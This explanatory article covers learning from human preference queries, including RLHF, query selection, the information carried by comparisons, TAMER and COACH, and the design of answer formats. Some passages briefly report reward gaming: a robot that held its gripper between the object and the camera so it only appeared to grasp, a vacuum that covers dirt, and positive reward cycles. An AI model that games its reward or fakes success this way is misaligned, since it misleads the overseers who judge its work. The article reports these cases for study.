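# Learning from human preference queries

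## What a preference query is and why a system would ask one

A preference query is a question that asks a person which of two or more alternatives is better. A machine learning system can use a series of answers to estimate what the person wants and adjust its behaviour to match. The technique is suited to goals that people can recognise more easily than define, such as how a robot arm should hand someone a cup or how a car should merge into traffic. Developers of language models use a version of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to shape how their models reply.

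Suppose someone wants a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. A person watches two video clips of the robot, each a second or two long. In one, it pitches forward onto its front. In the other, it tips backwards, leaves the ground for a moment and lands badly. Neither is a backflip, and the person is asked which comes closer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used 900 such queries, answered in less than an hour, to train the robot to flip, land upright and repeat. The researchers answered the queries themselves, so the hour doesn't include the time a newcomer would need to learn the task.

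### The query loop

One answer does little by itself. The queries form part of a cycle, which for the backflip ran like this:

1. The robot acts, at first at random, and the system records what happens.
2. The system cuts two short clips from the recording and shows them to the respondent.
3. The respondent picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to judge. One answer to one query is a label.
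4. The system revises its estimate of what the respondent wants so that it fits the labels so far.
5. The system trains the robot to do well by that estimate, then returns to the first step with clips of the new behaviour.

The estimate makes the method practical. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the same work, puts the robot's practice at about 70 hours of simulated time. Nobody watched all of it, because the estimate supplied the grades and the respondent judged only a small sample to correct the estimate.

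Asking questions throughout training matters too. In one test, Christiano and colleagues asked every question at the start, using a simulated respondent (a program that answers in place of a person). In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not score any, repeating the same rally endlessly. Clips of a beginner give little evidence about skilled play, so an estimate based on them alone covers only part of the goal.

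*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes systems that learn a numerical score for behaviour, systems that predict which of two actions the person would prefer, and systems that fit the behaviour directly to the preference labels. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), direct fitting was rarely used for years but has recently come back in the training of language models.

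### Reinforcement learning in brief

The robot is usually trained with reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning by trial and error. At each moment the robot is in some state, here the positions and speeds of its joints. It takes an action, here a set of forces at those joints, and arrives in a new state. A policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the record of states and actions from start to finish. Each backflip clip shows a segment, which is a short piece of a trajectory.

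A reward function gives behaviour a number, higher for better. In its commonest form it assigns a reward r(s, a) to each action a in each state s, and the return of a trajectory ξ is the total:

R(ξ) = Σ r(s, a), over all the state-action pairs in ξ.

Many algorithms also discount later rewards, which means giving them less weight. A reinforcement learning algorithm tries actions, observes the rewards and changes the policy to raise the expected return. It does not check whether the reward function describes what anyone wants.

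Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given. With preference queries, the system has to infer it from the labels, assuming that the respondent prefers ξ to ξ′ when R(ξ) is greater than R(ξ′). People do not follow that rule perfectly, and a choice model describes how they depart from it. When a choice has no later consequences, there is no sequence of states to consider, and the problem becomes a dueling bandit, in which a learner finds the good options in a set by comparing them in pairs.

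### Four ways to convey a goal

The robot's owner could write the reward function instead of answering queries. Researchers at OpenAI did this for comparison, and it took them two hours. Their formula multiplies the robot's backward roll by a factor that grows with its height and, more weakly, with the effort at its joints and its backward slide. They had to choose weights for those three terms (0.3, 0.1 and 0.05), which can't be derived from the idea of a backflip. The robot did flip, though they judged the flip a lot less elegant than that of the robot that learned from labels.

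Anyone who writes a reward function has to foresee how a machine might satisfy it. Wirth and colleagues give the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt, and so may cover the dirt up. Other goals are hard to express as numbers. In planning cancer treatment, a patient's death ought to count as infinitely bad, but standard algorithms can't handle infinite values, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that people write a reward with particular training situations in mind, and that the same reward can mislead in situations they never considered.

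In practice, designers write reward functions by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight publications whose teams described how they designed their reward functions. All eight teams had adjusted weights or terms by hand until the learned policy satisfied them. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues observed experts doing this under controlled conditions and found evidence of overfitting, meaning that the reward functions were tuned too closely to the conditions in which they were designed. The experts also tended to judge how good each single action was, whereas the algorithm maximises total reward. For example, a modest reward for standing near a goal looks sensible for one step, but over many steps it can add up to more than the reward for arriving.

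Instead of writing a reward function, a person can demonstrate the task, and inverse reinforcement learning then looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstration. A single demonstration can replace many queries. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) tested this with simulated respondents. One demonstration plus ten queries brought the estimate as close to the true reward function as 30 queries alone did in a driving simulator, 35 in a lunar-landing game and 20 with a simulated robot arm.

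But a person can only give a demonstration if they can perform the task, and few people could flip a one-legged robot by setting the forces at its joints. Even an ordinary robot arm can be hard to control. In a user study by Bıyık and colleagues, 15 people steered a real arm from a keyboard, and many struggled. Some of the reward functions the system inferred from five demonstrations put so much weight on avoiding an obstacle that the arm never reached for its target. Participants preferred a version that used one demonstration and 15 queries, although they did not rate it as easier to use, and several complained that each query took about 45 seconds to produce.

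Some problems with demonstrations would remain even with better controls. Kaufmann and colleagues note that demonstrations generally do not identify a reward function with any certainty, that a learner has difficulty outperforming its demonstrator, and that people often do not act as they would want a machine to act. For example, there is evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

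In scoring, a person gives each behaviour a number, say from 1 to 10. They don't have to perform the behaviour themselves, and the scores record how much better one behaviour is than another, but they must keep the scale steady from one item to the next. Bıyık (2020) observes in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that people find it hard to put values on behaviour. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people seemed to give them more consistently than scores, though they did not measure this. They did measure how well a system learns from each when the answers are perfect. On simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because returns varied so widely in size that the system had trouble predicting them. On Atari video games, neither did consistently better.

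Later evidence is more favorable to the alternatives. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments and found that other kinds matched or beat comparisons. The best results generally came from descriptions, which attach a value to a whole cluster of similar situations. But a program computed every answer from the true reward function. It produced the ratings by sorting returns into ten bins, which also removed the problem of size that had hampered the scores in 2017. The experiment therefore leaves open whether people could supply such ratings, and the case for comparisons rests largely on that question. Graded comparisons, which let people say more than which option wins, are a middle ground. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites findings that they teach a system more than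 strict two-way comparisons.

Comparing behaviours requires the least of a person, who needs only to recognise the better one. The contractors who labelled clips for Christiano and colleagues were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task and averaged three to five seconds per query. Recognising the better behaviour still takes some knowledge. For the Atari tasks, contractors were told to play the game for five minutes first. On Qbert, where short clips can be confusing, the system that learned from human labels never beat the first level. People can also judge only what they see. In the OpenAI work, one robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

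### The one-bit limit

Comparisons are easy to answer but provide little information. Bıyık and colleagues note that a comparison of two alternatives yields at most one bit, the amount of information needed to settle an even choice between two possibilities. Ten perfect answers can therefore identify one candidate among at most 1,024. The 900 labels used to train the backflip, if we treat them all as two-way answers, held at most 900 bits, about the storage needed for 112 characters of plain text.

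Real answers fall short of the limit for two reasons. One is predictability. If the system gives probability p to one of the answers beforehand, the most it can expect to learn is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which equals 1 when p is one half and drops to 0.47 when p is 0.9. The other is error. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that experts erred on 12.8% of their pairwise answers. If such errors fall at random, an answer carries at most 1 − H(0.128), or about 0.45 bits.

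A system that chooses queries only by how hard their answers are to predict can make errors in those answers worse. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car that has learned only that its passenger's preferred merging speed is between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 would be better splits that range in half, but no passenger could tell the two speeds apart, so the answer would be random and the car would learn nothing from it.

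An answer with more possible values can carry more information. A ranking of three alternatives has six possible outcomes and can carry up to 2.6 bits, and a ten-point score can carry up to 3.3. But Wirth and colleagues doubt whether people can reliably pass on the extra information.

### Three aims that call for different questions

Because each answer carries so little information, a system has to choose queries that suit its purpose. It may need to learn the person's reward function, perhaps because it will later plan in places the person never saw. In that case, researchers judge the queries by how closely the learned reward function matches the true one. In a user study, *CRED* (2026) gave participants task instructions that fixed the true reward function in advance. On a tabletop robot task, the reward functions learned from its queries had a median correlation of 0.97 with the true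 one, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two rival methods.

Often the system needs only a good policy, and much of that precision is then unnecessary. Suppose a delivery robot works in a building without stairs. Its owner's feelings about stairs are part of the reward function, but asking about them would not change what the robot does. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that many reward functions lead to the same best behaviour, so queries that tell them apart bring little benefit. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a method that applies this idea. It keeps a set of policies that could still be the best and chooses queries that help decide among them, provided that their returns differ enough to matter. Ellis and colleagues let the designer define when two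 reward functions count as equivalent, for instance when they rank trajectories in the same order. They report improvements of up to 85% over the standard approach in learning reward functions that carry over to new settings.

A person teaching a robot may also want to see it improve. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, explain why the most informative queries can fail to show this improvement. These queries compare alternatives that the system's current reward estimate rates as equal, because the system cannot predict which one the person will prefer. In their model, reward is a weighted sum of features of the behaviour. Once the estimate is nearly right, the search for ties leads to alternatives with a reward close to zero, so the person keeps seeing mediocre behaviour even as the system learns. Their remedy draws candidates from the region that earlier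 answers favoured, sorts them into clusters and shows the centre of each, so that the options are distinct and increasingly good.

Learning preferences accurately and showing people good options can conflict. In simulations with four features, the most informative queries recovered the reward function more accurately than the method of Dennler and colleagues, with an alignment of 0.93 against 0.88 (1 is perfect), but the latter showed better options throughout. With 32 features, their method did better on both measures. They then had 14 people, a convenience sample of university students, teach two real robots by ranking three behaviours at a time. Participants also ranked three methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), giving the new one an average of 1.48 and the information-seeking one 0.63, the lowest of the three. The robots' behaviours had four and six features, and the simulations suggest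 that with so few features the least popular method was probably learning people's preferences best.

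## Early systems that learned from people's choices and reactions

People were steering programs with their choices and reactions decades before the 2017 backflip experiment. Computer artists bred pictures by picking the ones they liked, decision analysts worked out which questions to ask a patient, and robotics researchers gave learning programs positive and negative feedback by hand. The phrase "interactive machine learning" came into general use after a 2003 paper of that title by Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen. Their tool let a person paint over parts of an image to show a classifier what to look for, see where it went wrong, and paint again to correct it.

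### Picking by eye

In his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*, the biologist Richard Dawkins described a program that drew branching figures called biomorphs. Each figure's shape was determined by a set of numbers, called its genes. The user chose which figures to keep, and the program bred the next generation from them with small random changes. This method, in which a person's choices replace natural selection, is called interactive evolution.

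Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, used the method to make plants, textures and animations. Each of his plants grew from 21 genes, such as how often a stem branched, and breeding went like this:

1. The program copies the parent's genes to each offspring. Every gene, stored as a number from 0 to 1, has a chance of about 0.2 of shifting by a random amount of up to 0.4, so about four of the 21 change.
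2. It grows a plant from each new set of genes and shows the plants in a grid.
3. The user picks one or two.
4. If the user picks two, the program can mate them, taking each gene from one parent or the other at random. It then returns to the first step.

For images, Sims replaced the list of numbers with a formula that gives every pixel a colour from its coordinates. A mutation could change a number, swap an absolute value for a cosine, or wrap the whole formula in a new function, so the range of possible pictures had no fixed limit. The formulas soon became unreadable and users generally gave up trying to understand them, but they only needed to recognise a good picture to use the system.

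Users had to inspect many candidates. Sims found that plants took 5 to 20 generations to become acceptable and that interesting images often took 10 to 40. With 20 to 40 candidates per generation, a user could have to inspect 200 to 1,600 candidates to get one interesting image. Genetic algorithms that score candidates with a formula often use 100 to 1,000 per generation, more than any person would be willing to judge. Hideyuki Takagi's 2001 survey, *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, treated user fatigue as the field's main practical problem.

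Part of the problem is that interactive evolution discards information from the choices it collects. Picking one image out of 20 can convey up to 4.3 bits, more than four pairwise answers can, but the program keeps only the winner's genes. It doesn't learn what the winners have in common, so a user who dislikes green may have to reject green pictures in every generation. As future work, Sims suggested saving people's selections, learning from them what makes an image succeed, and generating new images to match, which he called a difficult challenge. Such a program would contain what researchers now call a reward model, an estimate of a person's reward function learned from labels.

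### Asking only what could change a decision

Decision analysts started with an explicit model of what a person wants, the utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. Finding those numbers took long interviews, which Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) tried to shorten in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*.

Their example was prenatal testing. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for Down's syndrome or neither, and then decide whether to end the pregnancy. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage, and the one that is more accurate and can be done earlier raises it more. The best course depends on how she feels about a miscarriage, about a child with Down's syndrome and about not knowing. Many clinics set these preferences aside and recommended tests to every woman over 35.

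The standard way to measure such feelings is a preference query called the standard gamble. The respondent chooses between an outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, the lottery has an expected utility of p, and choosing the certain outcome implies that its utility is at least p. In a conventional interview, the interviewer varies p until the respondent has no preference, then starts again on the next outcome, and the model for prenatal testing had 108 outcomes.

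Chajewska and colleagues instead started with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from other women's answers. Their program finds the best plan under that distribution, then estimates how much the woman would lose, on average, by following this plan instead of the one that is truly best for her. If the expected loss is small enough, it stops and recommends the plan. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest value of information, uses her answer to update the distribution to a posterior, and repeats.

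The value of information of a question is the expected utility of the best plan after hearing the answer, minus the expected utility of the best plan now:

VOI = P(yes) · EU(best plan after yes) + P(no) · EU(best plan after no) − EU(best plan now).

Suppose plan A is worth 0.6 for certain, while plan B leads to an outcome whose utility is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. B is worth 0.5 on average, so the program would recommend A. Asking whether B's outcome is worth more than 0.5 yields a full bit of information and raises the expected utility from 0.6 to 0.675. Asking whether it is worth more than 0.6 yields slightly less than a bit but raises the expected utility to 0.68, because 0.6 is the point where the better plan changes from A to B. Chajewska and colleagues proved that when the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the best threshold to ask about always lies at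 a point where two plans tie. The program therefore has to check only a limited number of thresholds, even though p can take any value.

They tested the method on utility functions that an earlier study had collected from 51 pregnant women, estimating the distribution from four fifths of them and trying the questions on the rest. With a loose stopping rule, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss of utility was at most 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1. With a stricter rule, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions and the average loss was at most 0.015. The questions were also fairly easy, since p was on average 0.21 away from the point where the woman would have been indifferent, and the program mostly avoided choices between nearly equal options. But the answers came from stored utility functions, so the test left out the fatigue and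 inconsistency of real respondents. The researchers also had too few utility functions to learn how a woman's feelings about one outcome relate to her feelings about another.

The method also looks only one question ahead. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) describes a case where this fails badly. Six outcomes are arranged in a ring. The person values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05 each, but the system doesn't know which two she prefers. For each neighbouring pair, one decision leads to either outcome with equal probability. There is also a safe decision worth about 0.75.

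Before any questions, each gamble is worth about 0.35, so the system would choose the safe decision. If it asks about one outcome and learns that she loves it, two pairs remain possible. The best gamble is then worth 0.95 if the system has guessed the pair correctly and 0.5 if it hasn't. The average is 0.725, still below the safe decision's 0.75. If she dislikes the outcome, the gambles are worth even less. No single answer can change the decision, so every question has a value of zero and the one-step method asks nothing. Yet after a favourable first answer, a second question would identify the pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95.

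To avoid the flaw in the simpler one-step calculation, Boutilier planned the whole interview. He modelled it as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of a series of decisions in which the decision maker can't see the true state directly. Here the hidden state is the person's utility function. The system can either ask a question, which carries a penalty, or make its final decision and stop, and it has to allow for wrong answers. The problem can't be solved exactly because there are infinitely many utility functions and questions, so Boutilier approximated the long-run value of each question in advance. For a problem with four outcomes this took over three hours, after which choosing a question took a few hundredths of a second. In preliminary results, the system generally asked few questions, but errors in the approximation often sent it into loops or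 led it to ask questions that made no sense.

### Finding a picture with a model of taste

In 2007, *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, by Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, applied decision analysts' concern for asking good questions to a problem artists face. An artist who wants a surface to look like brushed metal has to adjust several settings, with names like "Fresnel reflectance coefficient", that interact in ways that are hard to predict. Brochu and colleagues had the artist make a series of choices between two rendered images instead of adjusting sliders. They preferred choices to ratings because a person's use of a rating scale tends to drift over time.

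Unlike interactive evolution, their system learns from every choice. It assumes that each image x has a value f(x) to the user, and that the user perceives this value with some random error. The probability of choosing image r over image c is then

P(r over c) = Φ((f(r) − f(c)) / (√2 σ)),

where σ is the size of the error and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. When the two values are equal the probability is one half. As the gap grows, the choice becomes more predictable.

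To estimate f, the system uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs are likely to have similar values. A choice between two images therefore also provides information about images that resemble them. For any combination of settings, including ones the user has never seen, the model gives a predicted value μ(x) and a standard deviation s(x), which is large where the system has little evidence.

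The system could now show the image with the highest predicted value, but it might miss something better in an unexplored region. Or it could show the image it is least sure about, which might be hideous. Expected improvement balances the two aims. It measures how far, on average, a new image would exceed the best predicted value so far, μ_max, counting any shortfall as zero:

EI(x) = (μ(x) − μ_max) Φ(d) + s(x) φ(d), where d = (μ(x) − μ_max) / s(x),

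and φ is the height of the normal bell curve. An image that the model rates 0.2 above the current best with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected improvement of about 0.20. One that it rates no better than the current best, but with a standard deviation of 1, scores 0.40. The second image is a gamble, but a bad result costs only one query and a good one could be much better than anything so far.

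Brochu and colleagues asked five people to find a target image among 38 materials by repeatedly clicking whichever of two images looked more like it. One image was always the system's current best guess. In 50 searches with each method, people needed an average of 8.6 clicks with expected improvement, 17.9 when the system chose the image with the most uncertain value, and 18.4 when a randomised scheme spread the images across the settings. Neither the participants nor the experimenter knew which method was running. Brochu and colleagues suspected that the uncertainty method kept picking extreme settings, whose images revealed little about the others.

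The experiment is an early sign that choosing questions carefully can halve a person's work, and that a poor criterion for choosing them can be almost no better than chance. It tested the search more than the model of taste, since every participant had a target to match. The method also struggled as the number of settings grew. On artificial functions with two and four inputs, it found the maximum within 50 queries. With six inputs it did not, though it came closer than its rival. A later criterion, the expected utility of selection, also scores a question by how good the best option will be after the answer. APRIL, a 2012 algorithm, adapted this criterion to training policies.

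### Rewarding by hand

Breeding pictures and choosing a medical test both end with a single selection, but a robot has to act again and again. An obvious way to teach it, borrowed from animal training, is for a person to watch it and reward or punish it as it acts. Reinforcement learning already needs a number for each action, so it seems a person could supply that number by pressing a button.

Cobot was a program that lived in LambdaMOO, an online text-based community, and learned from its members when and how to join in. Isbell and Shelton (2001) report in *Cobot* that 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments over five months, and that it learned nontrivial preferences for some of these users. That is an average of only about 12 signals per person, so Cobot had little data from which to learn each person's preferences. It treated the signals as ordinary reward, which assumes that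 people give rewards and punishments the way the mathematics requires.

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested this assumption with a video game in which eighteen people trained Sophie, a simulated kitchen robot, to bake a cake. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the total future reward from each action in each situation. Trainers could send a reward between −1 and 1 with the mouse at any time. They could also attach a reward to an object by clicking on it, but the algorithm treated these rewards like any others. The instructions described the rewards as feedback and warned trainers that they could not tell Sophie what to do.

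Many people still tried to use rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded the empty bowl or baking tray while it sat on the shelf in front of Sophie. Nothing Sophie had just done could have deserved this reward, so they must have meant "pick that up". The algorithm instead applied the reward to what Sophie had already done. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the last object Sophie had used.

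Trainers also gave mostly positive rewards (69.8% on average). Most did so even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still making frequent mistakes. Some said in interviews that they thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that people stopped using punishment because Sophie did not visibly react to it.

When a trainer gives more reward than punishment, a system that maximises total reward can learn the wrong behaviour. Suppose a trainer gives a robot 1 point for each step towards a door and takes away half a point for each step back. The robot gains half a point every time it steps forward and back, and it can repeat this indefinitely, whereas reaching the door ends the task. Researchers later observed such loops and called them positive reward cycles.

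The trainers also gave more rewards per action as they went through the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected them to lose interest. They seemed to have realised that Sophie improved in jumps, after a restart, and that their efforts were working. A reinforcement learner benefits most from early rewards, so the later ones were less useful. Still, 17 of the 18 trainers taught Sophie to bake the cake, which suggests that the mismatch mainly made training less efficient.

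### Two ways to read a trainer's signals

Later systems adapted the learner to the way people give feedback. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). They reasoned that a person who praises an action has already considered where it will lead. The learner can therefore treat each signal as a judgment of what it has just done and doesn't need to add up future rewards.

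TAMER learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's signal for action a in state s. At each step it does the following:

1. It checks whether the trainer has sent a signal since the last step. If so, it compares the signal with its prediction and adjusts Ĥ to reduce the error. It ignores silence, because the trainer may be satisfied or may have left the room.
2. It takes the action with the highest predicted signal in the current state.

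TAMER always takes the action with the highest predicted signal from the trainer. It can still try new actions, because a trainer who dislikes an action keeps punishing it until its predicted signal falls below that of another. When a program acts several times a second, a signal can't be matched to a single action, so TAMER spreads it over the recent actions that the trainer could have been reacting to.

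*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) reports that its system cleared an average of more than 50 lines of Tetris by its third game, about ten times faster than the best programs that learned without a person. Because the system considers only immediate approval, it also has no incentive to pace back and forth collecting praise. But TAMER depends on the trainer's standards staying fairly stable, and Knox and Stone suspected that trainers would demand more as the system improved.

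MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that the problem was real by finding that people scored the same action differently depending on what the learner had done before. People recruited online trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones, scoring each step from −50 to 50. On its first two walks, the dog went straight through the green for some trainers, took a safe but roundabout route for others, and took the best route for the rest. On the third walk, every dog took the roundabout route. The first step of that walk was identical for all trainers, starting from the same square, but it earned an average of +9.8 from those who had seen the dog walk through the green, −18.3 from those who had seen it take the roundabout route, and −10.8 from those who had seen it take the best route.

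MacGlashan and colleagues took this as a guide to what feedback means. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is how much better it is than the learner's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the expected return from following that policy throughout. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. For a learner that nearly always takes the worst, the middle action has an advantage of about 5 and deserves praise. Once the learner has mastered the best, the same action has an advantage of about −5. And as an action becomes habitual its advantage shrinks towards zero, which fits trainers who stop praising what a learner already does well.

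Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the trainer's signal f as an estimate of the advantage and changes the policy directly:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, π(s, a) is the probability of the action, ∇π is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and α sets the size of the step. Any praise makes the action more likely, and any scolding makes it less likely. In TAMER, by contrast, weak praise can make an action less likely. MacGlashan and colleagues taught a wheeled robot running TAMER to stay put near a ball by rewarding it many times in quick succession. When they later gave it a single reward for staying, the prediction for staying fell below the prediction for moving forward, and the robot moved.

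With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following the ball or shuttling between two objects, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed on the two that the trainer built up from parts. This was more a demonstration than a fair comparison, because the trainer was one of the researchers and used techniques that COACH was designed to exploit. Later papers adapted each method to neural networks. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended TAMER to tasks with high-dimensional inputs, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) applied COACH to Minecraft, where the program learned from raw pixels.

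### What comparisons fix and what they give up

Much of the trouble with rewards given by hand comes from having to decide what counts as neutral. Different trainers set this zero point in different places and move it as the learner improves. Comparisons have no zero point, so if a respondent adds the same bonus to every step, two clips of equal length gain the same amount and the preference between them stays the same. The dog's trainers were judging its step against a route they remembered, whereas a comparison would have shown them both routes on the screen. A choice between two finished clips also can't be mistaken for an instruction about what to do next, and a respondent's slow reactions don't attach the answer to the wrong moment.

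These arguments rest on how the question is designed. None of the kitchen, TAMER or COACH experiments had people teach the same task by comparisons, so they show problems with reward buttons but don't show that comparisons do better. The kitchen trainers wanted to tell Sophie what to do, which suggests a different remedy, because a comparison doesn't let them do that either. In a 2006 companion paper, also titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal modified Sophie to accept guidance as well as rewards, and a second group of users taught it significantly better on several measures.

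Hand-given reward also has advantages over comparisons. A trainer can react at the exact moment a robot turns the wrong way, whereas a preference between two clips leaves the system to work out which of their many actions made the difference. The trainer also chooses when to give feedback and can concentrate on whatever is going wrong. The robot doesn't have to prepare a second alternative, and its behaviour changes visibly almost at once. For a short task with an attentive person beside the robot, two minutes of giving reward may well work better than an hour of answering queries.

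A model of the trainer's feedback becomes more useful when the learner needs far more practice than anyone can watch. COACH learns only while someone is giving feedback, whereas TAMER can keep learning without the trainer because its model predicts the feedback the trainer would have given. The quality of those predictions depends on what the trainer saw and judged. For the backflip robot, judgments of a small sample of clips taken throughout training were enough.

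## Designing a question that people can answer

A comparison avoids the problems of the reward button only if people can see the difference that matters and have a way to report it. The designer of a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee across a desk can show people two routes or six, ask for a favourite or a full ranking, play the whole journey or two seconds of it, and tell them what to watch or leave them to notice it. These choices affect how much the designer can learn from an answer, how long it takes to give and how often it is wrong.

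### Picking, ranking and grading

Suppose the robot shows k routes. A respondent who picks the best has k possible answers, so the choice conveys at most log₂ k bits. A respondent who ranks them all has k! = k × (k − 1) × … × 1 possible answers, which raises the limit to log₂(k!) bits. More routes take longer to watch, so it helps to divide each limit by k.

| Routes shown | Bits from picking the best | Per route | Bits from ranking all | Per route |
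|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.53 | 2.6 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 4.6 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 0.43 | 9.5 | 1.58 |

Picking a favourite from four routes yields no more information per route than picking from two. Ranking them yields more because each route is compared with several others. A ranking of four routes settles six pairs but conveys only 4.6 bits, because some pairs follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

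*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared six answer formats with 360 people to see how much effort the extra information takes. Half steered a program that shortened news articles and half steered one that adjusted the colours of photos, with 30 people per format on each task. In each round, a person judged the program's latest attempts. After four rounds, the program began using the answers to choose new settings, and the person could stop when satisfied or continue to a limit of 20 rounds.

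Ranking a list took longer per round than comparing a pair, but the time per item did not differ significantly. If that holds generally, ranking four options could convey more than twice as many bits per minute as comparing pairs. However, people who ranked summaries did not finish in fewer rounds than people who compared pairs. Those who could rank with ties were more satisfied with the results (74 out of 100 against 64). The researchers used an algorithm suited to each format, so these results reflect the algorithms as well as the formats.

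Ranking can also be more tiring, even when it yields preferences faster. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ten experts produced more preferences in the same time when they could compare clips in groups, but they found it more mentally demanding than choosing between two. One of the best performers said this while also praising the group tool.

A respondent can also report how strongly they prefer an option. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which 87 people compared pairs of chatbot replies to their own past questions. They answered on a five-point scale from one reply being "much better", through "about the same", to the other being "much better". Such a scale can carry up to 2.3 bits, but its main benefit may be to show which labels are reliable. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same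 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same reply 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% where they had first called it much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so 58.6% is further above chance than it would be with only two possible answers. The researchers kept only the clear preferences for their reward model, which left 291 of 821 usable judgments.

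Ou and colleagues recommend having people rank items by placing them on a scale from "Terrible" to "Excellent", which records the size of the gaps between items as well as their order. On photos, this format beat all five others, whether judged by people's own ratings or by the system's estimate of their preferences. On summaries, it had no significant advantage over formats that recorded only the order.

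Finer scales take more mental effort to use. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), people who used sliders to set exact numerical limits rated the task as more mentally demanding than comparing pairs or ranking. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a way to estimate the strength of a preference without asking for it, by treating a quick answer as a sign of a strong preference. Its synthetic tests used response times generated by models of human choice that link speed to strength. In practice, a slow answer might only mean that the text was long or the person was interrupted.

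Designers can also combine ratings with comparisons. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that ratings can be cheaper to collect than comparisons, but that a thumbs-up means different things to different people. Earlier comparisons make a later rating more useful because they relate the items to each other. If people have already compared B with A, C and D, a new rating of B can also change the system's estimates of the other three.

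### "About equal" and "cannot tell"

When people must choose between options they can't tell apart, such as the two merging speeds described earlier, they answer at random, and the system treats the answer as a preference. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) adds a third answer, "About Equal", which indicates that the two options have similar rewards. It also raises the maximum information per answer from 1 bit to 1.6 bits.

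A respondent may answer "cannot tell" because they do not understand the clip or lack the knowledge to judge it. The answer therefore provides no direct evidence about the reward, but the designer can learn from it that the question needs revision.

If an interface offers only one of the answers "equal" and "I don't know", people use it for both meanings. All six formats in the study by Ou and colleagues had an "I don't know" option, and people who had to rank summaries without ties used it more than people who could mark items as equal. Some of those answers probably meant "equal". An extra option also helps only if the learning algorithm can use it. The algorithms that learned from pairs and rankings in this study did not model either answer, so the researchers discarded both.

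### Asking for the reason

A choice alone doesn't show why someone made it. If someone prefers a route that is both slower and farther from a laptop, the system can't determine which difference mattered. A feature question asks for the reason directly, for instance by having the respondent name the feature that led to the choice. This works only if designers have defined features that people understand.

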